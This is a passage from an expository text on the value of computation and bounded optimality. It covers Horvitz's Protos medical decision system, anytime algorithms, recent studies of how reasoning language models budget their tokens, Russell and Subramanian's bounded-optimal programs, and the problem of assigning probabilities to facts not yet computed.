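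Suppose a doctor has to choose between treatments A and B, exactly one of which is right. The right treatment has a utility of 100 and the wrong one has a utility of 0. The program's current probability that A is right is 0.7, so giving A immediately has an expected utility of 70. If finishing the calculation would show for certain which treatment is right, it would raise the expected utility to 100, a gain of 30 before accounting for the delay. If the delay reduces utility by 10, the doctor should wait, because 90 is better than 70. If it reduces utility by 40, waiting leaves only 60, so the doctor should give A now.

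No computation could add more than 30 here, and most would add less, because they change the probability without settling the question. A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose that a minute's work will leave the probability of A at either 0.8 or 0.6, with equal chances. The doctor would give A in both cases, so the average is still 70 and the work is worth nothing, even though it would make the program's belief more accurate. Now suppose that the work has a 75 per cent chance of leaving the probability at 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance of leaving it at 0.1. If it falls to 0.1, the doctor switches to B. Either way the chosen treatment has a 90 per cent chance of being right, so the work is worth 20.

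Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turn this into a general definition. Let φ be the probability that the program would report if it finished its calculation. Until then the program is uncertain about φ, and its best estimate, m₀, is the average of the values φ might have. After a further time t it will have a new estimate, mₜ, which it cannot yet predict exactly. In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of computation is

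EVC(t) = E[ maxₐ U(a, mₜ, t) ] − maxₐ U(a, m₀, 0)

where U(a, m, t) is the expected utility of taking action a after a delay of t if the probability is m, maxₐ picks the best action, and E averages over the estimates the program might reach. The cost of waiting is already in the first term, because U falls as t grows. The program should continue while EVC(t) is positive for some t, and act once no t makes it positive.

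If waiting does no harm, this value cannot be negative. The program's possible future estimates average out to its present one, so a doctor who planned to give A whatever the result would still expect 70. A doctor who switches to B only when the result makes B look better can therefore expect to do at least as well. Good's 1967 theorem about free information rests on the same reasoning.

The definition treats the result of a calculation, like the result of a blood test, as something the agent doesn't know yet. But the network's tables already determine φ, so a perfectly coherent agent could not be uncertain about it. Horvitz and his colleagues accept this departure from coherence because without it a program could not use decision theory to reason about its own unfinished calculations.

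### Answers that improve with time

Knowing when to stop is useful only if the program has an answer when it stops. The backward chainer that solves CHAIN has no answer until it reaches the fact that pump 3 is off, so interrupting it halfway wastes the work. In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that always has an answer ready and improves it as time passes. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, and so on, and keep the best move from the last search it completed.

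The year before, Horvitz had listed the properties he wanted from such methods. The value of the answer should change without sudden jumps as the method gets more time (continuity), should not fall with extra time (monotonicity), and should reach the ideal with enough time (convergence). He noted that these methods usually take longer to finish than all-or-nothing methods, because producing useful partial answers takes extra work.

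For belief networks, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013), in *Bounded Conditioning*, a paper they first presented in 1989, describe a method that reports an upper and a lower limit on a probability and moves them closer together as it runs. It builds on a technique by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Inference is hard when the network has loops, meaning that more than one path joins the same two nodes. Pearl's technique picks a few nodes that would break every loop if their values were known, and supposes each combination of values in turn. Each combination gives a network without loops, which a program can solve quickly. If wᵢ is the probability of combination i given the evidence e, then the probability of x is the weighted average

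P(x | e) = Σ wᵢ × P(x | e, combination i)

Bounded conditioning solves the combinations in order of weight, starting with the heaviest. Whatever an unsolved combination would contribute, it must lie between 0 and its full weight. So after j combinations the limits are

- lower limit = the sum of wᵢ × P(x | e, combination i) over the j solved combinations
- upper limit = lower limit + the total weight of the unsolved combinations

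This method reasons by cases and weights each case by its probability, which suits CASES. In the network for CASES, arrows run from each sensor to "call maintenance" and to the report that at least one sensor has failed. These two paths between the sensors form a loop, which fixing the state of sensor 1 breaks. Suppose that, given the report, sensor 1 has failed with probability 0.6. The program first considers the case where sensor 1 has failed. Maintenance is then certainly needed, so the lower limit on the probability that it is needed rises to 0.6, while the upper limit stays at 1. The program then considers the case where sensor 1 works. Sensor 2 must then have failed, so both limits become 1. But if calling maintenance is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, the program can make the call after the first case. CHAIN has no loop, so the program solves it in a single pass and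 has no useful limits until it finishes.

The limits narrow faster when the weights are more unequal. Fifteen two-valued nodes have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations to fix. If all are equally likely, solving 6 per cent of them closes 6 per cent of the gap. If each node independently has a 75 per cent chance of being true, the heaviest 1,941 combinations, also about 6 per cent, carry 69 per cent of the weight, so solving them closes 69 per cent of the gap.

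The main test network was ALARM, a model of intensive care with 37 nodes. Fixing five of them breaks its loops and leaves 108 or 144 combinations of values to solve, depending on which five. Horvitz and colleagues report a typical run in which the gap between the limits halved about every 36 seconds. At that rate, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size in two minutes, whereas solving all 144 combinations at 12 seconds each would take almost half an hour.

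The method is less precise when observations arrive quickly. The program can weight the combinations exactly only after it has finished processing the earlier evidence. If a new observation arrives before then, the program can only set limits on the weights, which widens the limits on the diagnosis.

### Estimating the gain before computing

To use the value of computation, Protos needs to predict how its estimate might change. Horvitz and colleagues proposed a simple approximation, which assumes that φ is equally likely to lie anywhere between the present limits and that the gap between them will shrink at a rate the designers measured in earlier runs. For each place where the narrower gap might end up, the program works out which action it would then take.

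Suppose that in the example of the two treatments, the limits on the probability of A are 0.4 and 1. The midpoint is 0.7, so A is worth 70 as before. B would be better only if φ were below 0.5, and then only slightly. The chance of that is one in six, so a complete calculation is worth about 1.7, before accounting for the time it takes. The earlier value of 30 applies only when the calculation ends in certainty, whereas here it will end in a more accurate probability.

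Halving the gap would leave the limits 0.3 apart, with a midpoint between 0.55 and 0.85. The doctor would give A at any of these midpoints, so the next round has no value. A program that looks only one round ahead would stop, even if the complete calculation took almost no time. Protos can look more than one round ahead, but not to the end, and Horvitz lists better lookahead among the improvements it needs.

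### One decision

In one of the dissertation's cases, a patient suddenly shows very low blood pressure, an extremely fast heartbeat and low oxygen in the blood. The physician has ruled out everything except left-ventricular failure, in which the heart's main pumping chamber is too weak, and hypovolemia, in which the body has too little blood or fluid. Hypovolemia is treated by giving fluids and heart failure by removing them, and the wrong treatment can threaten the patient's life.

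The physician asks Protos, which has these utilities:

| Treat for | Patient has | Value at once | Rate of loss per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypovolemia | Hypovolemia | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Heart failure | Hypovolemia | 0.40 | none |
| Heart failure | Heart failure | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Hypovolemia | Heart failure | 0.05 | none |

The value of the right treatment decays exponentially with delay, but never falls below that of the wrong treatment. Treating hypovolemia correctly after t seconds is worth 1.00 × e^(−0.0001t). Heart failure is more urgent, so the value of treating it correctly decays at ten times the rate.

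If p is the probability of heart failure, then at the start the two treatments are worth

- for hypovolemia: (1 − p) × 1.00 + p × 0.05
- for heart failure: (1 − p) × 0.40 + p × 0.20

These are equal when p is 0.8. The physician should treat for heart failure only above that threshold, because the right treatment does much more good for hypovolemia than for heart failure.

Protos already has two findings: the patient's heart is pumping little blood, and the patient has no history of heart failure. It now receives a measurement showing high pressure in the large veins near the heart, and it has to update p. The update involves 108 combinations at 8 seconds each. After 9 seconds, Protos has solved one of them, and the upper limit on p has dropped below the threshold. The threshold rises over time, so solving the other 107 combinations could not change the decision. Protos stops and recommends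 treating for hypovolemia.

Horvitz measured the benefit by running the calculation to the end and using the exact probability to value each policy. The reported values imply that p was about 0.295. An infinitely fast computer would have recommended the same treatment immediately, with an expected utility of 0.72. Protos's recommendation after 9 seconds also had an expected utility of 0.72, to two decimal places. Waiting 865 seconds for the complete calculation would have reduced the treatment's value by 8 per cent if the patient had hypovolemia, and lowered the recommendation's expected utility to 0.66. Protos's gain of 0.06 over the complete calculation comes entirely from saving time, since all three policies choose the same treatment.

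A second patient had a history of heart failure and normal pressure in the veins, and a delay in treating hypovolemia was twice as harmful. Protos stopped after 89 seconds and 11 combinations, when its estimate of the value of going on reached zero. The threshold still lay between the limits, so the better treatment was still uncertain. Protos recommended treating for hypovolemia. The exact probability favoured heart failure, so a perfect instant answer would have been worth 0.23, while Protos's was worth 0.21.

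The complete calculation would still have been worse, at 0.18. By the time it finished, the value of correctly treating heart failure would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.08. On these figures, a physician who waited for the exact probability would also have treated for hypovolemia, but more than twelve minutes later. Protos might have done slightly better by computing longer, because its estimate of the value of computation became positive again at 120 seconds, beyond its lookahead.

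### How much Protos gained

The dissertation also tests Protos on a smaller network with 31 nodes, for a patient with either pneumonia or congestive heart failure. The gains vary with the utilities:

| Decision | Combinations solved | Perfect answer at once | Protos | Complete calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or hypovolemia, first patient | 1 of 108 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Heart failure or hypovolemia, second patient | 11 of 108 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
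| Pneumonia or heart failure | 4 of 24 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Pneumonia or heart failure, other utilities | nearly all of 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last case the exact probability was close to the threshold, so Protos had to do almost the whole calculation before it could choose. But choosing the worse of two almost equally good treatments does little harm, and the losses from delay were also small.

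The largest gain in the dissertation is 0.51, for a patient with either pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. There, the right treatment for pneumonia loses half its value in under a minute and a half, far faster than it would in any hospital. Horvitz says he exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay. His networks were not complex enough to test the method under realistic time pressure, and physicians usually have longer to think.

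The tests involved no patients, so they don't show that Protos improves medical care. The values were calculated from the utility tables and the network's own exact probabilities. If the network was wrong about heart failure, both the quick and the slow answers would have been wrong, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Within these limits, Protos shows that a program can often get most of the value of a consistent belief without doing the long computation needed to reach it. This requires knowing how fast the bounds on the probability will narrow and how much is lost with each minute of delay.

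### Rationing tokens

Language models that reason before they answer also have to decide how long to compute. They write out intermediate steps in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every extra token takes time and money. Most of them decide when to stop using only patterns learned in training, rather than an explicit formula like the one in Protos.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether such models can divide a limited budget. They set exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, showing the points for each problem and giving one token budget for the whole exam. The model could work on the problems in any order and skip any of them. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

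A good exam candidate would spend time where it is likely to earn the most points, which is the value of computation with lost points on other questions as the cost. The models mostly started at the top and worked down. The table gives the average correlation between the tokens a model spent on a question and three features of the question, where 0 means no relation:

| Tokens spent, against | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
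|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

When given 20 questions, the open models did substantial work on only about eight. In a set of 10-question exams, the models used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. In another test, the hardest questions came first and the easiest were worth the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked through the questions roughly in order, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first.

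Telling the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. The open models' coverage of the 20-question exams rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but the points affected their allocation no more than before. Fan and colleagues also put each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the tokens. On 20-question exams this beat the models' own allocation by 5 points on average, though separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may do better.

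### Does length track difficulty?

The link between tokens and difficulty in short exams might suggest that models adjust their computation to what a problem deserves. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) go further in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, claiming that models learn to balance computation against its benefit even when their training does not penalize its use. They tested DeepSeek R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3 on 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle lists 3 to 16 variables that can be on or off, and a number of trials with their outcomes. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a known rule, such as "both must be on", and the model has to find the pair.

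The models' reasoning grew steadily longer with more variables and more trials. It was longest for XOR, the rule that exactly one of the two variables must be on, and for its opposite, XNOR. With few variables the models usually tested one pair after another, but with more variables they tended to go through the trials and eliminate pairs. They used elimination less often under XOR and XNOR, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

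That difference makes sense because elimination makes slower progress with XOR for the effort of keeping track of the remaining pairs. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If eight variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome, the rule "both must be on" leaves only the 28 pairs among those eight, while XOR leaves 64.

Hu and colleagues conclude that rational use of resources emerges from long reasoning itself. The results on length don't establish this, because any procedure that goes through cases takes longer when there are more of them. A truth-table program, for example, takes longer on larger problems even though it never calculates how much time to spend. The change of method is better evidence, but it is also limited. Another language model classified the methods, agreeing with human judges on 86 per cent of a sample, and the best statistical model of the choice of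 method explained only a modest part of the variation.

These models also faced no tradeoff when they reasoned for longer. In the exams they did, and the link between difficulty and effort weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to difficulty rather than a plan, since a model that has started a hard problem keeps going. The two studies are compatible if models put more effort into hard problems without assessing whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

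### Adding a controller

Protos separated the program that computed probabilities from the one that decided whether to continue. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a similar separation at Meta for agents that make hundreds of calls to a language model. Worker calls attempt the task, check earlier attempts or repair them. A controller summarises what the run has achieved, proposes next steps and decides which is worth running with the remaining budget. It then gives workers the chosen step and the earlier results they need. In the comparison system, "direct control", the same model picks each step in a single call after reading the whole history.

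They tested both systems with three models on mathematical proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini) and reconstructing a program from its documentation and behaviour (ProgramBench). The budget was 1,200 calls for ProgramBench and 100 for the others, and the controller's own calls counted toward it. Scores are percentages, with direct control first and the separate controller second:

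| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The separate controller scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though some of the differences are too small to mean much on their own. At smaller budgets its overhead could outweigh the benefit. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 per cent with the controller and 62.7 per cent without it. Good's Type 2 rationality requires an agent to recognise that deciding how to think also uses resources.

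Part of the gain may come from working for longer. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18 per cent of its allowed calls, while the separate controller used most of them. But with Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls as the budget grew and gained only 2.6 points, so extra calls alone do not explain the whole gain. The systems also differ in how they store and summarise earlier work, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of explicitly weighing options. The controller weighs them in words, without computing anything like EVC(t).

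Dahal and colleagues also found that an agent in these runs sometimes had a correct solution in memory but submitted a different one, which is a failure of availability. The workers' confidence in their own answers did not always indicate which answers were correct. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one only 55 per cent of the time (counting ties as half, with chance at 50 per cent). The controller's verdicts ranked the correct answer higher 88 per cent of the time.

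### When more computation makes things worse

In all the cases so far, computation could waste time, but its result did no harm. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that extra computation can lower an agent's success, even ignoring the time and resources it uses. They note that the classical theory assumes the value of extra computation is never negative.

The experiments used three small models in six environments, including fact-checking, online shopping, programming and a crafting game. At each step, the agent could take its first choice of action or use extra computation, such as simulating several actions and picking the one that seemed best. The value of the extra computation was the agent's average success with it minus its average success without it.

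The value of extra computation varied between tests. On questions that require several documents, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 49 per cent with no extra computation to 97 per cent with extra computation at every step. On FEVER, the fact-checking test, the same model's score fell from 37.0 to 32.2 per cent with a method that computes more when several sampled answers disagree. That method also used 16 times as many tokens as no extra computation. In Plancraft, the crafting game, a method with a fixed thinking budget reduced success from 29.8 to 16.3 per cent.

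The classical argument assumes that an agent's new estimates are right on average and that it weights them according to their reliability. In the example of the two treatments, A is right with probability 0.7. If a further computation identifies the right treatment only 60 per cent of the time but the doctor always follows it, the expected utility falls from 70 to 60, so the value of the computation is minus 10 even if it uses no time or resources. A doctor who knew how unreliable the computation was would keep giving A, and its value would be zero. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply to an agent that trusts its later estimates too much. Li and colleagues locate this failure in agents that use the same model to propose actions and to evaluate them.

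Protos had some protection against this, because its limits always contained the network's exact probability. A language model has no such guarantee, and its uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate when it should think more. On FEVER, the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation was +0.43 for Llama-3.1 but −0.16 for Phi-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent may be uncertain because it has several good options, which simulation can compare, or because it lacks evidence, in which case simulation only extends poorly supported reasoning.

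Their remedy is to learn from experience, much as Horvitz measured in advance how fast his limits narrowed. At random moments during practice runs, their system tries both the first choice and the choice after extra computation, and records which works better. It then trains a simple rule, separately for each model and environment, to predict when extra computation will help. This rule had the highest success rate among the methods for rationing computation in 16 of 18 combinations of model and environment. But in Plancraft, Qwen3-4B succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time with the rule and 29.8 per cent with no extra computation.

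## Bounded optimality: judging the program instead of the choice

Protos compared the value of further computation with the time it would take, but working out that value was also a computation. Deciding whether to do that computation would take another, and so on without end.

### Lipman's answer to the regress

The regress raises a difficulty for any theory that explains imperfect choices as the best use of limited thinking. If an agent can't find the best action because searching takes too much computation, why assume it finds the best way to search? The economist Barton Lipman took up this question in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991).

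In his example, an agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The agent has the number in front of it, so its information settles the choice. But the agent hasn't tested the number, and Lipman treats the answer as uncertain for it, using impossible worlds as Hintikka did. If the agent thinks both answers equally likely, each option is worth $100. If it knew the answer, it could take the better option and expect

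0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

so a test is worth up to $50. The possibility of testing gives the agent new options, such as using a calculator, and new doubts, such as whether the calculator can handle 500 digits. The agent can resolve those doubts in further ways, for example by buying a book of algorithms.

Lipman represents this as a growing series of sets. The first contains only the actions. The next adds procedures for resolving doubts about the actions, the one after that adds procedures for resolving doubts about those procedures, and so on. The theorist constructs the series, and the agent does not have to think through it. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set that already contains every available way of resolving doubts about its own members. At a fixed point no decision is left outside the model, so the theorist can assume that the agent takes whichever option seems best to it.

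The finite levels together may not be enough, because a procedure could perform one computation from every finite level in turn, and such a procedure would belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the series past the finite levels, using transfinite numbers. He proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The finite levels are enough if computations have finitely many possible outputs, every procedure has a limited number of steps, and each computation draws on a limited number of levels.

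The proof shows that a suitable model exists but not how to construct it. It also takes the agent's impressions of its options as given, and these may be badly wrong. An agent that is sure, for no reason, that the number is prime will take the $100 without testing the number. So although Lipman answers the charge that such theories are inconsistent, an engineer can't use his result to decide when a pump controller should stop computing.

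### Looking one computation ahead

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave engineers a practical method, described most fully in their 1991 article "Principles of Metareasoning". Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Like Protos, their program estimates the value of computation, but separately for each possible next step. It performs the most valuable step, repeats the comparison, and acts when no step is worth the time it would take.

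Russell and Wefald made two simplifying assumptions to limit the computation such estimates require. The program considers computations one at a time, not in sequences, and it values each as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Yaxin Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a student's summary of a chapter from their book, calls these the meta-greedy and single-step assumptions.

These assumptions can fail in CHAIN. Suppose the controller has stored the three premises but not combined them, and assigns a 5 per cent probability to the premises implying that valve V must be opened. As in the earlier example, the loss is 20 for leaving the valve shut when it should be open and 2 for opening it unnecessarily. The expected loss is 1 for leaving it shut and 1.9 for opening it, so for now the controller would leave it shut. Each inference adds a loss of 0.1.

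- After the first inference, the controller would believe that the tank is uncooled. It would not yet have applied the rule about the valve, so it would still leave the valve shut. The value of this inference on its own is −0.1.
- The controller cannot make the second inference without the result of the first, so the second is worth nothing on its own either.
- Both inferences together have a 5 per cent chance, by the controller's estimate, of preventing a loss of 20. Their value is 0.05 × 20 − 0.2 = 0.8.

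A controller that looks one inference ahead therefore stops before the first inference and lets the tank overheat. A designer could have it evaluate pairs of inferences, but just ten possible inferences make 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", but it worked well in the board game Othello. Their program, MGSS*, soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search, which searches to a fixed depth and skips branches that can't affect its choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, and MGSS* examined significantly fewer of them.

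MGSS* had to evaluate all the replies to a position at once. Russell removed this restriction in a later version, MGSS2, which can stop after a few replies (Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper he first presented in 1990). It also ignores any position that could not change which move looks best. The preliminary results against alpha-beta were:

| Alpha-beta depth | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
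|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta examined about 61 times as many positions as MGSS2. The 6 to 2 score is weaker evidence, since a player would win at least six of eight games against an equally strong opponent about one time in seven. The position counts also leave out the time MGSS2 spent deciding which positions to examine.

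### Choosing a program

MGSS2 does not calculate whether its method of choosing search steps is worth the time it takes, because Russell made that judgment when he wrote the program. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian base a definition of rationality on this. They interpret Good's Type 2 rationality as requiring the best deliberation for each decision, and they argue that the difficulty of finding that deliberation disappears only when we judge the whole program instead of its separate decisions.

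Suppose that a machine M can run any program in a set L. The value of a program l is

V(l) = Σ p(e) × U(l, e)

where the sum runs over the environments e that the machine might face, p(e) is the probability of each, and U(l, e) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in e. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value. Horvitz had used the term more loosely in 1987.

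The definition takes time into account because U depends on when the machine acts. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time. Russell and Subramanian estimate that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, 2 to the power of about 67 million, so at least one must have the best expected tournament score. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists for such a machine, whereas no real machine can be the ideal agent of decision theory except in trivial environments.

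### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that reads zip codes and sends letters to bins. The machine must sort or reject each letter before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. It has several rules for reading a zip code, and slower rules are more accurate. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer from the best rule that has finished.

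If the next letter arrives at a known time, the best program is the most accurate rule that finishes before then. If each second of delay lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the rule with the highest accuracy after subtracting that penalty. If the arrival time is uncertain, a list of rules can do better than any single rule in it.

In a simplified case, rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs rule 1 and then rule 2, it has the answer from rule 1 between 2 and 7 seconds and the answer from rule 2 after that. The program's value is

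0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The same calculation gives the value of the other programs:

| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.21 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0.25 |

Several programs tie for first place, and rule 3, the most accurate, never finishes in any of them. Running all three rules takes 14 seconds, and the next letter always arrives before then.

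With more rules, the designer needs a quick way to find the best list. Russell and Subramanian show that at least one optimal list has its rules in order of increasing quality. With 40 rules, that still leaves 2⁴⁰ lists, about a trillion. Their method builds the best list from the best shorter lists, in time proportional to the total running time of the rules multiplied by the square of the number of rules. If the rules take 1, 2, and so on up to 40 seconds, that product is about 1.3 million.

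They tested this in a simulation with 40 neural networks that had those running times. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent after one second and 93 per cent after three. The machine did best with about six letters a minute. At that rate the optimal list scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network with the same computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because it usually had at least a rough answer when a letter came early.

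### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict optimality is a demanding standard. A program can fail it because it wastes a single instruction, and a small change in the machine can make a different program optimal. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare sorting methods by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program l meets this standard if there is some fixed number k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment,

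the worst result of l on a machine k times faster ≥ the worst result of any other program on the original machine

The definition compares the programs' worst results among environments of the same complexity. It speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because the program itself controls how long it runs.

This weaker standard lets a designer write one program for many kinds of deadline. The program runs a method suited to a deadline of 1 second, then methods suited to 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three mail rules, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, then runs rule 1 for the 2-second deadline, rule 1 again for the 4-second deadline and rule 3 for the 8-second deadline. The whole sequence takes 11 seconds on the original machine, so rule 3 doesn't finish in time and the program's value is 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, rule 3 finishes after 2.75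 seconds and the program's value is 0.55, higher than the best program's 0.25 on the original machine.

In this example, a machine four times as fast is enough for any deadline. For a deadline of t seconds, the program must finish a method designed for at least t seconds. The first such method takes less than 2t seconds, and the shorter methods before it take less than 2t seconds altogether, so the total is less than 4t seconds. If the separate methods are only asymptotically optimal, the machine must be even faster.

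The definition puts no limit on *k*, so a program that needed a machine a billion times faster would also qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a qualifying program "unless *k* were enormous".

### Conclusions that are not worth deriving

An agent that stores the premises of CASES and is uncertain whether it should call maintenance is incoherent under decision theory, but it may still be boundedly optimal.

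Suppose that the pump controller's machine can run only two programs. One is a plain backward chainer, which cannot solve CASES. The other also reasons by cases, and the additional search delays its answers at an average cost of 0.1 per question. One question in a thousand depends on reasoning by cases, and failing to answer it costs 50. Reasoning by cases therefore gains

0.001 × 50 = 0.05

per question, which is less than it costs. The backward chainer is the bounded-optimal program, although it will never derive "call maintenance" from premises that imply it, however long it runs. On a machine four times as fast, the delay would cost only 0.025, and the program that reasons by cases would be better. The same failure to draw the conclusion would then be a fault in the design.

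Doyle also allowed an agent to leave out conclusions that are not worth drawing. He judged each set of beliefs by its expected utility for the agent at that moment, whereas Russell and Subramanian judge the policy that produced it. The backward chainer will sometimes fail to call maintenance when the call is worth far more than the time needed to work it out. Its program can still be the best one available, because the additional search would take up time on all the other questions too.

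The definition doesn't mention beliefs. An optimal program might keep two contradictory log entries because checking for conflicts would reduce its performance more than the occasional mistake does, or it might consist of fixed responses and store no beliefs. Bounded optimality can therefore justify a gap between what an agent stores and what it can use, but we still need a theory of belief, such as those in the earlier sections, to describe the gap.

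### Who finds the best program?

Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who defends bounded optimality as a goal for designers, acknowledges that finding an optimal program is usually intractable. Nobody can test all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes. Russell and Subramanian could find an optimal program for the mail sorter because they considered only lists of ready-made rules.

They expect the weaker, asymptotic standard to help with larger systems, because a designer can build them from parts that meet the standard and then divide the time among those parts. Learning can also help. If a learning method finds rules within 0.01 of the best available for each running time, and estimates their quality to within 0.01, the resulting mail program is at most 0.03 worse than the optimal one. Given enough examples, this guarantee holds with high probability, but only for this simple type of program.

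A designer can also spend months on a program that will make millions of decisions, while the controller may have only seconds for each one. This makes the regress less pressing, but the designer still has to decide when to stop looking for a better program. In 1997 Russell restated the case for bounded optimality and argued that adding another level of metareasoning inside the agent does not help, since someone must then decide how much of that reasoning to do. An agent can still use metareasoning, as MGSS2 does, as one part of a program that we judge by its results.

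Das also notes that there is no obvious way to decide which problems the designer should expect. That decision can change which program is best. If letters arrive exactly 8 seconds apart, the best mail program is rule 3 alone, with a value of 0.7, while running rule 1 and then rule 2 is worth only 0.5. When letters arrived at random moments within 10 seconds, rule 3 was worth less than rule 2. The program for many deadlines depends less on what the designer expects, but it needs a faster machine. It also handles only uncertainty about time, so it doesn't help a designer who failed to expect handwritten zip codes.

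Some dependence on the environment seems right, since deadlines vary between settings. Decision theory also relies on probabilities, but they are the agent's own, and the agent can revise them. A bounded-optimal program revises its estimates only if the designer expected revision to be worthwhile. If the designer's probabilities were wrong, the program may be optimal by definition and still perform badly.

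The definition also doesn't help an agent in the middle of a decision. A controller that has to set the valve in the next second can't search for the program it ought to be running. Russell and Subramanian could reply that they meant the definition for designers, who choose which program a machine runs. That reply works less well for agents that learn. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent whose program is too small to settle on one lasting design will have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete. Such an agent would be its own designer, and would have to decide how much of its limited time to spend rewriting itself.

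## Probabilities for facts not yet computed

Bounded optimality sets no standard for an agent's degrees of belief. But an agent that has to act before it finishes a calculation needs an estimate of the answer, and Leonard Savage's problem about π shows that the laws of probability rule out a sensible one.

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would probably give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7. Experience supports this estimate, since 99,800 of the first million decimals of π are 7s. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this digit to show that such an estimate conflicts with coherence. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A claim can't be less probable than one that implies it, so this claim must have probability 1. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its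 negation probability 1 and the claim probability 0. The estimate of 0.1 is therefore incoherent either way.

Savage wanted the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, but this requires the probability of 1/10 that coherence forbids. Suppose the agent wins $1 for naming the digit correctly. A guess is worth 10 cents and a correct calculation guarantees the dollar, so calculating is worth 90 cents more than guessing, before its cost. The agent should calculate if that costs 50 cents and guess if it costs $2. A coherent agent cannot make this comparison because it is already certain of the digit.

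### Early replies

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in 1967 with "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He pointed out that Savage's problem is entirely general and concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. It therefore applies to CHAIN as well as to π. His remedy was to tie coherence to what the person has worked out. In place of the standard rule about implication, he requires only that

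if the agent knows that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

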